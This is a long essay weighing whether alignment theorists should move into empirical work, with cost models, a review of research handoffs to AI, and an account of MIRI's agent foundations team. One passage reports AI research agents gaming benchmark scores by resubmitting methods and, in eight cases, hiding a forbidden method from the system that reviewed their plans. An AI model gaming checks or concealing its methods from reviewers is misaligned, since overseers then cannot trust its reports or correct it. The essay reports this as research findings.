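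In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with the ideas in OpenAI's papers if and when they understand them, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well. In alignment, a proof that nobody understands could still certify a system, provided the definition it uses is right. But it would be less useful for discovering that the definition is wrong, which people often do by seeing how the proof works.

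### Sorting research by how people can check it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research according to how well people can evaluate its results. The easiest kind to evaluate aims to raise a number. Next is what he calls normal science, where experiments gradually expose mistakes. He puts most empirical alignment research in this category. Last is conceptual research, which people can evaluate by little except thinking about it. Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating work that people can check by experiment, by formal methods such as proof, or by both.

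His division differs from the one between experiments and theory because, within theory, proofs are easy to check and definitions are hard to check. The table applies his division to the kinds of work in this section. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Kind of work | How people check it | Human skill likely to stay scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a benchmark score | By the score | Choosing what to measure |
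| Open-ended experiments | By further experiments and expert review | Deciding what to test and what a result shows |
| Proving a stated theorem | With a proof checker or expert readers | Stating the right theorem |
| Choosing definitions and assumptions | By argument and counterexample | Seeing where a definition misses what people want |

The scarce skills in the first and last rows are nearly the same. An experimenter building a test for deception and a theorist defining deception both have to make a vague worry exact without losing what mattered about it. A theorist who is good at this can use the skill in either role, which favours work on definitions and measurements, between pure theory and full-time experiments.

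Drawing conclusions about safety from experiments also takes conceptual judgement. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider how a developer would decide whether a powerful new model is safe to release. Researchers can't safely test this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and somebody has to judge what the results imply about the model's safety.

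Somebody also has to combine the evidence from different tests. If each of ten tests has a 50% chance of missing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in 1,024. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be 50%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be a bigger problem when AIs do the research, because copies of one model have the same training and weights and so tend to make the same mistakes. Training AIs to win human approval also tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

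This work seems well suited to a probabilist or a philosopher of science. But Bowkis and colleagues say that human judgement on such tasks is systematically flawed, so mathematical training doesn't guarantee that someone will do it well. There is stronger evidence that the skill is needed than that theorists have it.

One online forecast estimated how easily AI could speed up ten areas of research. Its creator scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including the quality of feedback, the need for insight and the dependence on computing power, then weighted and combined the scores. The ratings averaged the forecaster's own judgements, made over about a week, with those of three AI models. Alignment theory came last with 4.0. AI control, which tries to keep even an untrustworthy model from doing harm, got 5.8, and interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, got 5.5. The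 five safety areas averaged 5.2, compared with 6.5 for the five areas that make AI more capable.

The forecast rates alignment theory at only 1.4 for feedback, on the ground that it is very hard to tell whether anyone is making progress. That rating is fair for definitions but much too low for proofs. Raising it to 6 would lift theory's total to about 5.4, almost level with interpretability. The result also depends heavily on theory's perfect 10 for needing little computing power, which contributes more than 70% of its weighted total. The forecast is therefore more useful for finding out what the answer depends on than as a prediction.

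A low score can support either staying in theory or moving to empirical work. If AI is slow to learn conceptual work, human theorists will stay useful for longer, and the forecaster advises human researchers to concentrate on conceptual thinking and leave engineering-heavy work to AI. But a low score could also mean that conceptual work won't be ready in time whatever the theorists do, in which case their work would make no difference even if AI couldn't easily replace them.

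To help conceptual work catch up, Carlsmith would automate empirical alignment research first and use it to test methods for supervising AI on questions that people can't easily check. Automated conceptual research would come afterwards, with better safeguards. The plan still needs people who can recognise good conceptual work. Carlsmith worries that alignment, as a young field, has few examples of good research to train AI on and few experts to give feedback. A strong theorist could provide both the examples and the feedback.

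### Handing an unfinished agenda to AI

If AI systems are going to do research, a theorist may not have to finish anything. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can be valuable when timelines are short. The argument depends on a handoff, in which people pass unfinished research to AI systems to continue. It has four steps:

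1. At some point, AI systems will be able to carry research forward, and people will have some say in what the systems work on.
2. People can direct them well only towards lines of research that somebody already understands well enough to explain.
3. Research done now increases the number of such lines and makes them clearer. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.
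4. Work that humans alone couldn't make practical for decades can therefore still matter if AI takes over within a few years.

Nesov is thinking particularly of agent foundations and decision theory, since work on controlling and interpreting current models is more likely to be useful soon anyway. Unlike Manheim's point that timelines might turn out long, Nesov's argument is meant to work even for someone certain that they are short. But it works only if there is a period when AI can do research and people can still steer it.

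The argument shows that unfinished theory can be worth something, but not that it is worth more than an experiment. Experimenters can hand over their work too. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study relied on benchmarks that people had built. The size of the benefit matters to a theorist deciding whether to move, and the replies to Nesov give several reasons to think it might be small.

The people who control the computing power may not be interested in a research agenda. A commenter argued that an agenda will fail if the leaders of AI companies don't respect it, so its supporters should work on their credibility. Another replied that several companies have nearly equal models, so outsiders can pursue whatever they like as long as one company sells access. Others doubted that this would last, because companies might keep their best models for their own research or stop selling them because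 of the danger of misuse. If progress speeds up, a 90-day lag could become an enormous gap in ability.

OpenAI's mathematical results are a partial test of this. At the end of November, nearly 12 weeks after the Navier-Stokes announcement, the model behind it was still not public. Most of its October results needed only a few hours of computing, which outside theorists could afford if they had access, but the Navier-Stokes solution needed a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars. Computing power therefore seems to be a smaller obstacle for theory than the objection implies, except on the hardest problems, and access seems to be a larger one. A theorist who works at a company or has contacts there is better placed to carry out a handoff.

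Another commenter feared that a mistaken agenda would entrench bad ideas. An experiment by Chen and colleagues bears on this. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea, which the agents had to try first and could then drop, and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Evidently, bad human ideas didn't hold the agents back for long, but good ones didn't help them much either. The lack of benefit from good ideas seems to weaken Nesov's argument.

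But all 60 runs began from the survey of published research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a test on models that cave in to users' opinions, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. For the same fault, 98% of the agents' methods built on a single published approach. The test compared only one run with the survey and one without, but it suggests that a body of written research can steer AI agents even when one person's suggestion doesn't. A theorist may influence them more by publishing a clear, well-connected set of results than by leaving a list of promising ideas.

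Benchmark scores also showed those agents when to drop an idea, but a mistaken definition of agency wouldn't lower any score. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues responded to criticism of their design by adding caveats, and a system that behaved this way could spend a long time refining an agenda that should have been abandoned. The danger would be smaller if theorists also handed over their failed attempts and said what would convince them that the agenda was wrong.

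Several replies warned that it is risky to trust an AI system with alignment research when the system itself needs that research done on it. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden method from the system that reviewed its plans. These agents didn't try hard to avoid detection, but a more capable system with its own aims might.

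Proof checking gives theory an advantage here, because Lean verifies a proof the same way whoever wrote it. If a theorist gives an AI system an exact statement to prove, people don't need to trust the system, but they do if the theorist gives it a vague idea and asks for the right definition. Trust is therefore a strong objection to handing over half-formed concepts but a much weaker one to handing over well-posed conjectures. One commenter drew a similar conclusion, that when AI assistance is near, the most important things to produce are ways of verifying an approach and evidence about whether it will ultimately work.

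The only figure in the discussion is a commenter's guess that short timelines cut the usefulness of long-term research by "probably a factor of 10". Researcher A, who can count on only the early years after a switch, should leave theory if a unit of it is worth less than 0.48 units of experiments. If an unfinished result is worth a tenth of a finished one, A should stay only if finished theory is worth at least 4.8 times as much as experiments. If cheap AI labour also halved the value of A's experiments, that threshold would fall to 2.4 times.

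A factor of ten may even be generous for some work. If an AI researcher is 50 times as fast as a person, a year of human proof-writing saves it about a week, so handing over this kind of labour is worth very little. Human work is worth much more to hand over if it changes what the AI works on or gives people a way to check the result that they would otherwise lack, because greater speed alone provides neither.

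The last objection is that the argument is suspiciously convenient. It implies that people who have spent years on theory can carry on, and one critic called it a way of feeling better about what they were already doing. That doesn't make the argument false, but it does seem to apply too broadly. Commenters soon extended it to research on ageing and to an exotic proposal for emulating brains, and people could claim the same benefit for almost any unfinished project.

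A theorist who really believed in the handoff would also work differently. The changes one commenter listed include making the agenda credible to the people who run AI companies, preparing to supervise large numbers of agents, and postponing engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap. A theorist who cites the handoff but changes nothing probably has another reason for staying in theory.

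Theorists can also try a handoff now by giving a current model an unfinished agenda, letting it work for a week, and judging the result as severely as the original authors judged the papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. A second run without the agenda would show how much difference the agenda made. The test would cost a few thousand dollars, and if the model does as well without the agenda, the theorist will have learned that the agenda isn't yet directing the model's work.

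## Working out the decision for one researcher

A theorist can compare switching with staying in a small calculation. All its numbers are illustrative, and anyone using it should put in their own. One unit of value is what an experienced experimenter produces in a year, and the calculation needs four quantities:

- T is the number of years left before human research stops making a difference.
- s is the retraining time in years, during which the researcher produces nothing.
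- e is the yearly value of the researcher's experiments after the switch, with the newcomer's discount already taken off.
- a is the yearly value of theory that pays off as it goes, such as a definition that experimenters can use the same month.

A theorist who switches has T − s productive years and produces e(T − s). One who stays produces aT. Switching wins if e(T − s) is larger than aT, which means that

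T > es ÷ (e − a),

provided e exceeds a. If it doesn't, switching loses however much time is left, because the new work is no better than the old and retraining costs something.

Suppose e is 0.6, since people who change fields seem to lose about 40% of their output at first. Suppose also that a is 0.3 and retraining takes nine months, so s is 0.75. The break-even is then 0.6 × 0.75 ÷ 0.3, or 1.5 years. With three years left, switching produces 1.35 units and staying produces 0.9. With one year left, switching produces 0.15 and staying produces 0.3.

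Very short timelines therefore count against retraining. A theorist who accepts the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and expects human work to stop mattering when it arrives, may have less than 1.5 years left to do useful work. That person should keep producing theory that colleagues can use immediately.

### Theory that pays only when finished

Other theory is worth little until somebody finishes it. Suppose a project takes five years and is worth W once finished, and the theorist sees a 25% chance of having one year left, a 35% chance of three years and a 40% chance of ten.

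| Years left | Chance | Switching | Theory that pays as it goes | Five-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 35% | 1.35 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 5.55 | 3 | W |
| Average | | 2.73 | 1.59 | 0.4W |

Staying with the project is the better choice if 0.4W exceeds 2.73, so W must be more than about 6.8. Five years of theory would have to be worth nearly seven years of an experienced experimenter's work.

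About 81% of the value of switching in this example comes from the ten-year scenario. Even if the theorist were certain of having ten years, W would have to exceed 5.55, and including the two shorter scenarios raises that threshold only to 6.8. Someone with these beliefs who switches "because timelines are short" is relying mostly on the assumption that experiments are worth more than theory over ten years.

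The calculation leaves out two effects that nearly cancel. A newcomer's discount should fade after about two years. If e then rises to 1, W must exceed 9.8. But a theorist who finishes the project in the ten-year scenario has five years left and could retrain then. Allowing for both effects brings the threshold for W back down to 6.4.

### What moves the answer

AI agents may both shorten retraining and make an extra experimenter less valuable, so one row of the table combines these two effects. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

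| Change | Break-even against theory that pays as it goes | W above which the project wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 years | 6.8 |
| Retraining takes three months | 0.5 years | 7.6 |
| e falls to 0.4 | 3 years | 4.6 |
| Retraining takes three months and e falls to 0.4 | 1 year | 5.1 |
| An unfinished project keeps a tenth of its value | 1.5 years | 5.9 |
| The project takes less than three years | 1.5 years | 3.6 |

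Faster retraining matters most to people who think they have very little time. Across the full range of scenarios, the fall in e matters more than faster retraining. If e fell to 0.3, no amount of time would justify leaving theory work that produces value along the way.

Unfinished theory keeps some value if AI systems can continue it, as *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues. If we use a commenter's guess of one-tenth, this handoff lowers the threshold only from 6.8 to 5.9.

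Finishing sooner makes the largest difference, because the project would then be useful in the three-year scenario as well. AI that proves theorems could shorten the project, a hope expressed in *Theoretical alignment's second chance*, but the time saved depends on how much of the work is proofs. If proofs take up 60% of the five years, having AI do all of them would leave two years of work. If they take up 30%, three and a half years would remain, which is still too long for the three-year scenario.

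The value of e also depends on whether experiments on current models can reduce the risk. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* considers someone convinced that no approach can help in the near term. They should choose long projects, even if a catastrophe will probably interrupt them, because they believe near-term work is useless. In the model, e is then zero and any positive W is enough. Few people can be that certain. A theorist who thinks e is equally likely to be 0.6 or zero should use the average, 0.3, and W must then exceed 3.4.

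### Is a year worth the same in every scenario?

The model gives a year of useful work the same value whether AI arrives soon or late. People often argue that work aimed at short timelines is worth more, because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, disputes this. Longer timelines give the field time to gain money, researchers and understanding, and also change how good the future is likely to be if people avoid a takeover.

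Forethought compares AI research becoming fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable with the 2035 date than with the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. It also estimates that the 2035 future would be 55–90% more valuable than the 2045 one, largely because it expects authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045. These estimates depend on judgements about politics, which are much harder to test than a researcher's productivity.

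If they are right, somebody who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 one to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that researchers who know the field well and can start immediately would manage this. A theorist who first needs nine months of retraining can't start immediately, so this argument is a stronger reason for experienced experimenters to concentrate on short timelines than for theorists to become experimenters.

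Changing the weights changes the threshold for W only moderately. If a year's work counts double in the one-year and three-year scenarios, W must exceed 8.1 rather than 6.8. If it instead counts 40% more in the ten-year scenario, the threshold falls to 6.5. A theorist with these beliefs would gain more from a better estimate of e than from a better theory of which timeline matters most.

### How published advice compares

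Much career advice implies that s is small. According to *AGI safety career advice*, an older guide, mathematicians and physicists often don't realise how shallow deep learning is as a field. They can start research with first-year undergraduate mathematics if they can code. The guide suggests that most people entering alignment who aren't already machine-learning researchers should prioritise empirical skills.

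More recent advice is similar. A Google DeepMind researcher who updated a guide to interpretability in September 2025 tells newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics and then learn by doing research. An adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours thinks efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety within three months. But becoming good at the work takes longer than getting started, or even getting a job. The DeepMind researcher thinks people take months to learn to generate good research ideas, and says his team often turns down promising applicants because their engineering is too weak.

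80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, much of which dates from 2022 and 2023, bases its advice more on the person. It says that someone with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science will probably suit theoretical alignment work, though there are fewer jobs in it. Even in 2026, the mathematical physicist who criticised ARC's agenda reported that one organisation's learning-theory team had stopped taking applications because it had too many. A theorist without a job should therefore multiply the value of staying in theory by the chance of finding a job there.

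80,000 Hours also argues that, for someone considering a PhD, personal fit probably matters more than when transformative AI arrives. In the model, this is right for theory that produces value throughout the work. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from the ten-year scenario to the three-year one still leaves switching ahead, 1.89 to 1.17, while a change in fit that halves e to 0.3 puts staying ahead, 1.59 to 1.37. The advice holds less well for a project that produces value only at the end, because the same shift towards short timelines raises the threshold for W from 6.8 to about 9.5.

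80,000 Hours also argues that PhD students can do useful work along the way and leave if timelines shorten, so a PhD isn't pure delay. This applies to retraining too. If a newcomer produces a third as much during retraining as just afterwards, they lose only six months of output over nine months of retraining, and the break-even falls from 1.5 years to one.

Qureshi (2026) interviewed Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who set out three scenarios ranging from artificial general intelligence by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He doesn't think everyone should bet on the shortest timeline. A senior official has influence now that a new graduate may not have for years, so the graduate has more reason to prepare for a later transition.

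Todd also warns against choosing a skill only because its value is rising. He sees little point in telling a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber instead, because the pay gap is large and may take a long time to close. Theory may be losing value while experiments gain it, but by the same reasoning, a theorist should switch only if experiments will be worth more than theory during the years they have left to work.

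These advisers mainly address people entering the field, who have no half-finished theory to abandon. For established theorists who do, W may matter more than anything in the advice.

### Three invented researchers

Lena has just finished a PhD in mathematics and can program a little. Omar has worked on agent foundations for ten years and believes he is two years from finishing a major project. Ruth writes conceptual essays about how AI systems might go wrong, and doesn't code. All three assign the same probabilities to having one, three or ten years left.

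| | Lena | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining time (s) | 6 months | 1 year | 18 months |
| Yearly value of experiments (e) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Yearly value of theory (a) | 0.2 | None until he finishes | 0.3 |
| Average value of switching | 2.88 | 1.72 | 1.18 |
| Average value of staying | 1.06 | 0.75W | 1.59 |

Lena should switch to empirical work. Even if her experiments were worth only 0.4 a year, switching would be worth 1.92, and staying would also require some retraining, because she hasn't yet learned the theoretical side of alignment. Theory about neural networks is a serious alternative. If she could learn it in three months and produce 0.5 a year, it would be worth about 2.5, close enough to the 2.88 for empirical work that a modest difference in talent could decide between them.

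Omar's decision depends on whether he is two years from finishing. If he is, the project is useful in both the three-year and ten-year scenarios, and staying is the better choice if W exceeds 2.3. If his earlier milestones took two and a half times as long as he predicted, his two-year estimate becomes five years, and W has to exceed 4.3. The decade he has already spent matters only insofar as it has brought him closer to finishing.

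He could also finish first and then retrain. This gives him little chance to run experiments unless the ten-year scenario comes true, but it adds 1.12 to the average value of staying. If the two-year estimate is sound, finishing and then switching is better than switching now whenever W exceeds 0.8. A theorist close to a useful result should usually finish it.

Ruth should not retrain as an engineer, because e is no higher than a. AI agents could change that by letting her run experiments after six months. If those experiments were worth 0.4 a year, switching would be worth 1.92, more than staying. Her advantage would then have to come from choosing good questions.

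The figure of 0.3 for Ruth's writing assumes that somebody uses the writing. If nobody does, she should consider options besides experiments. *Advice for entering AI safety research* notes that most conceptual work involves no coding, and its map of the field places that work next to both deep learning and governance, with many links to each. Todd told Qureshi that some of the field's main staff shortages are in communications and policy, and that people can move into such jobs within a couple of months. Ruth would need far less than 18 months of retraining for those jobs.

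### A twelve-week trial

The hardest number to guess is usually e, and a trial can improve the guess. Suppose a theorist thinks e is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.2, with a at 0.3 and nine months of retraining. Switching without a trial is worth 1.82 on average, and staying is worth 1.59. If a twelve-week trial revealed the true value of e, the theorist would switch only when it was 0.6. The average would then rise to about 2.1, after subtracting the theory work lost when someone tries experiments and goes back. That is about 0.3 more than switching without a trial, which equals a year of the person's theory work. A real trial is less conclusive, so it gains less, and twelve weeks is a large share of the time for someone with only a year left.

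A trial could run as follows:

1. Before starting, write down estimates of T, s, e and a, fix the end date, and ask two experienced experimenters to judge the results.
2. In weeks 1 to 4, learn the basics while reproducing part of a published experiment.
3. In weeks 5 to 8, run several small experiments of one to five days each, and predict each result before seeing it.
4. In weeks 9 to 12, work on one question where theoretical training ought to help, and write up the answer even if it is negative.

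The interpretability guide recommends projects of this size for beginners. Several small projects also provide better evidence than one large one, because even good researchers' projects often fail. The theorist should therefore assess the trial by their own speed and judgement, and give little weight to whether an experiment produced an exciting result.

To measure speed, the theorist can ask the experimenters how long they would have taken with the same AI tools. If a project took the theorist four weeks and would have taken the experimenters two, e is about 0.5, or less if the experimenters had to correct the conclusions. 80,000 Hours quotes a rough test from Google DeepMind's safety team, which was interested in interviewing engineers who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. AI agents make that test easier to pass and less informative, so the theorist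 should do some of the work without agents.

The written predictions test the researcher's judgement. A newcomer who is often surprised, and can't tell which surprises come from bugs, will need close supervision for longer than twelve weeks. It also helps to record each decision that mathematical or philosophical training improved, because such improvements are the main reason to expect a theorist to do better than another beginner.

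Measuring *a* takes less time. An established theorist can list their own results from the past two years and find out who used each one, and for what. Someone new to alignment theory can follow 80,000 Hours' suggestion to spend 10 to 100 hours reading about a topic and another 10 to 100 trying to produce new ideas on it. An experienced theorist should then judge those ideas.

The theorist needs to write down the stopping rules before the trial begins, when there is no result to defend. Within a project, the interpretability guide suggests changing approach after five hours without learning anything and considering a new topic after two days. After each sprint of a week or two, the default is to drop the project unless it is going very well. For the trial as a whole, a sensible rule is to return to theory if staying in theory comes out ahead in the new estimates, and to allow a single one-month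 extension only if an experimenter outside the trial wants the result.

### Signs of a bad switch and a bad stay

Even a good trial can lead to a bad job, so a theorist who switches should reassess the move after about six months. One sign of trouble is spending most of the week on routine engineering that colleagues or AI agents do better. Some of this is normal at the start, but it should take up less time each month. A second sign is that the theorist's earlier skills no longer affect what the team tests or concludes, which means the field has lost a theorist in return for an average junior engineer on the team. A third is drifting into work that makes AI more capable.

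For a researcher who stays in theory, the clearest warning sign is that nobody else uses the results. Even if other theorists praise the work, the researcher should be able to name someone who ran a different experiment, dropped a bad idea or proved something further because of it.

Milestones that keep moving are another warning sign. If a theorist has said "two more years" for three years running, the result is probably more than two years away. Replacing the goal with a more general one each time it comes within reach also postpones the result, and is harder to notice because it can look like ambition.

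Milestones may not suit some problems. In *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, an online discussion from 2026, one participant argued that many problems in agent foundations are either ill-defined or intractable. One example was the search for a theory of what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. No such situation exists, so philosophers have to settle what properties the theory should have before mathematicians can prove anything about it. The participant thought progress was possible, but only if someone could make such problems precise without losing their relevance to AI. If every precise version a theorist comes up with is irrelevant to AI, the theorist is probably working on the wrong problem.

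A former alignment theorist in the same discussion complained of the opposite failing, that people seem unwilling to live with a large unresolved question for years while still making cumulative progress on it. Some important theories began that way and might not have survived quarterly targets. But somebody with three years left can't wait a decade for an answer. A theorist who works this way is counting on either long timelines or a handoff, and should write down which, along with what evidence would change their mind.

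## What the field loses if its theorists leave

A theorist who compares what they would produce in theory and in experiments leaves out what they do for other theorists. Suppose six people work on a subject, and it takes three to train newcomers and check one another's proofs. When the first three leave, the field loses only what they would have produced. When the fourth leaves, the training and checking also stop, even though that person's comparison looked the same as the others'. Restarting the subject could take years, although nobody chose to end it.

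Agent foundations came close to losing its theorists in 2024, when MIRI's leadership decided to part with the team that worked on it. The researchers whose later work is public continued to work on theory, so the case shows what happens when theorists lose an institution. The field would lose more if they all retrained for empirical work.

### How MIRI parted with its theorists

MIRI (2023) announced that Malo Bourgon was its new chief executive and that technical research was no longer its top priority. Bourgon explained in a January 2024 strategy update that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, while politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. MIRI would now work mainly towards an international agreement to halt progress on smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon thought such efforts very unlikely to succeed,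 but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work. He also wrote that MIRI would continue its alignment research and expand the research team.

A dissenter argued in a footnote that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. The dissenter wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and to use its experience in agent foundations to develop frameworks for safety standards. That would have moved the theorists towards work on definitions and measurement.

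On 14 June 2024, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced, they had grown more pessimistic about the team's work producing significant results in time. Senior leaders considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group that would raise its own restricted funds, with MIRI as its legal and financial sponsor, as it was for AI Impacts. They rejected both options and did not explain why in the announcement.

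Money doesn't seem to have forced the decision. MIRI (2024) expected to spend $5.6 million that year and end it with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. Nor did everyone at MIRI expect artificial general intelligence soon. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast put it nine years away. Someone with that forecast sees an even chance of having more than nine years, which is long enough for many theoretical projects. Soares and Yudkowsky must also have expected little from the theory in that time.

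One reader asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause would stop sponsoring research that could make use of one. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he himself thought the world was better off with the work. He added that MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research.

Another reader had drafted an open letter against the closure because they thought AI systems might soon be able to help with this kind of theory and people should be ready to use them. The reader changed their mind after talking to the team, because an independent group could raise its own money, choose its own agenda, and no longer be part of an organisation that had lost hope in it. But the team had not settled on a leader or a shared agenda, so the reader expected most members to work individually under an umbrella organisation,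 at least at first.

### What became of the researchers

The field was already losing research to the closure before anyone left. Abram Demski, who with Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency*, a well-known introduction to the problems the team worked on, says in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone to the discussions that led to the closure, and later to looking for jobs and grants.

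Demski did not retrain. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him he would do better to continue roughly what he was doing. In his main project, he studies when an AI that can modify itself or build a successor will preserve the properties that make it safe. This is difficult because the successor may be more intelligent than its maker. The maker then can't predict the successor's behaviour in detail and has to trust it on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals.

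Demski first raised small amounts through Patreon, a site where supporters pay a creator directly. Comments under *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* mention sign-ups at $50 and $500, and one reader urged him to add a $10,000-a-month level so that a single donor could pay a researcher's whole salary. Grants and donations later covered his research for 2025 and 2026. In January 2026, he asked for money for 2027 in *Understanding Trust Project Update*.

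He has been productive on these terms. Two of the four mentees on his spring 2025 project became co-authors of his paper *Understanding Trust*, which treated self-modification as a separate kind of action with known and certain effects. A second paper dropped this assumption and gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, which is closer to a real machine's situation. MATS lists him as an independent researcher and a mentor in agent foundations.

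Sam Eisenstat, another former member of the team, has developed a theory of concepts he calls condensation. He gave a related talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, in September 2026. Garrabrant, Eisenstat and others have written about how descriptions of a system at different levels of detail can fit together. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, a survey page on whether different minds arrive at the same concepts, lists Garrabrant's and Eisenstat's work and estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work in the whole area.

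MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together with the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. In late 2025, MIRI (2025) was still supporting a small amount of alignment research in-house, and one employee, speaking personally, called the old team "a slam dunk at the time". MIRI could probably afford such a team again, but money alone wouldn't recreate the old team's habit of working together.

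The field seems to have lost several months of research to the closure, along with a place where a newcomer could get a job alongside experienced theorists. One benefit is that Demski has published more openly since leaving MIRI and has held some of his research discussions in public. He had felt burned out by secretive work there and believed that secrecy slowed research by cutting it off from feedback.

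### AFFINE and the attempt to train successors

AFFINE, a month-long seminar on aligning superintelligence, is one attempt to train more people for this kind of work. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) asked for $179,520 to host about 35 people at a chateau in the Czech countryside. With up to $1,616,120 in total, the organisers would also support about ten of them for another eleven months. By mid-February 2026, a private funder had covered the seminar but not the additional eleven months of support.

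Supporters of the proposal thought the field was already losing knowledge. Lucius Bushnaq, who later taught at the seminar, said graduates of programmes such as MATS often seemed not to have heard even the basic case for why alignment might be hard. If this continued, he was unsure the field would "even really remember what it was supposed to be about". Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about seven years on alignment at MIRI, warned that learning to approach the problem probably takes several years, with little feedback. He thought that without longer support, much of what people learned in a month might be wasted.

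Johannes Mayer, another of the later mentors, doubted that the organisers knew how to teach the main skill, which was to keep working on a confused question with no obvious next step. When he had tried to teach alignment research, his students escaped into easier tasks, such as studying linear algebra, because the path through a textbook is clear even when the mathematics is hard. Mateusz Bagiński, who designed the programme, answered that the organisers knew about this difficulty and would try to teach the skill, but expected most participants not to learn it.

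Thirty people took part, from 28 April to 28 May. The organisers told them that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Telling them outright that they were there for ambitious theory, not for anything they could make significant progress on in a month, worked better. They learned mostly from one another, using an app in which people marked the topics they were willing to explain.

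A month later, the participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. These ratings are the opinions of people who chose to spend a month there, and don't show that anyone can now do research they couldn't do before. The organisers had said in advance that the seminar would very likely produce no clearly promising results. It will take a few years to find out whether the seminar produced any theorists.

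The project is still fragile. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January, and its core team has asked for two months' pay at the minimum wage to prepare it. Their task list includes studying MIRI's old workshops. They can still ask people who worked at MIRI about them, including Demski, who was a mentor at the first seminar. If a similar project began ten years after all of those people had left the field, it would have only the written record.

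### What the option is worth

Option value is what it is worth to keep a capability that the field may or may not need later. For a theory group, a simple formula is

option value = p × d × w.

Here p is the probability that the field will need theory and still have time to use it, d is how many years of delay an existing group would save, and w is the value of a year of the group's work in that situation. One unit of value is again what an experienced experimenter produces in a year.

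Suppose p is 25% and w is 4 units. If an existing group could turn to the new problem in six months and a new one would need three years, d is 2.5. The option is then worth 0.25 × 2.5 × 4, or 2.5 units. But the group's members could have been running experiments instead. If each of the five researchers gives up 0.3 units a year, the group gives up 1.5 units in one year. The option is worth more than that as long as p exceeds 1.5 ÷ (2.5 × 4), or 15%.

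All these figures are illustrative. The table keeps the cost at 1.5 and p at 25% and changes one of the other two quantities at a time.

| Assumption | Option value | p needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2.5 | 15% |
| An existing group would save 5 years | 5 | 7.5% |
| An existing group would save 1.5 years | 1.5 | 25% |
| An existing group would save 1 year | 1 | 37.5% |
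| A year of the group's work is worth 1 unit | 0.6 | 60% |

A negotiated pause in AI development is the clearest case in which the field would use the option. A commenter on MIRI's announcement argued that advocates of a pause should try to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment, because a year's delay achieves little if nobody does useful research during it. If the pause lasts two years, an existing group gets 1.5 years of work out of it, while a new group is still training when it ends. If it lasts twenty years, an existing group still has a head start of 2.5 years, but that may not matter much over such a long pause, so w is lower.

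Progress could also slow without any agreement, for example because training larger models is no longer worth the cost. The field would then have time to build a new theory group from nothing, so the option of keeping the existing one would be worth less than one might expect from the extra years.

Theory could also become urgent if empirical methods stop working on stronger systems. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance of such a breakdown, but only part of that counts toward p, because the breakdown might come too late for anyone to respond. If there is enough time in half of those cases, they contribute only 10 to 15 percentage points, so this possibility alone barely offsets the loss in the example. The group's kind of theory would also have to be able to help with the failure. A group that studies how agents trust their successors may have nothing useful to offer if people can no longer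 interpret a network's weights.

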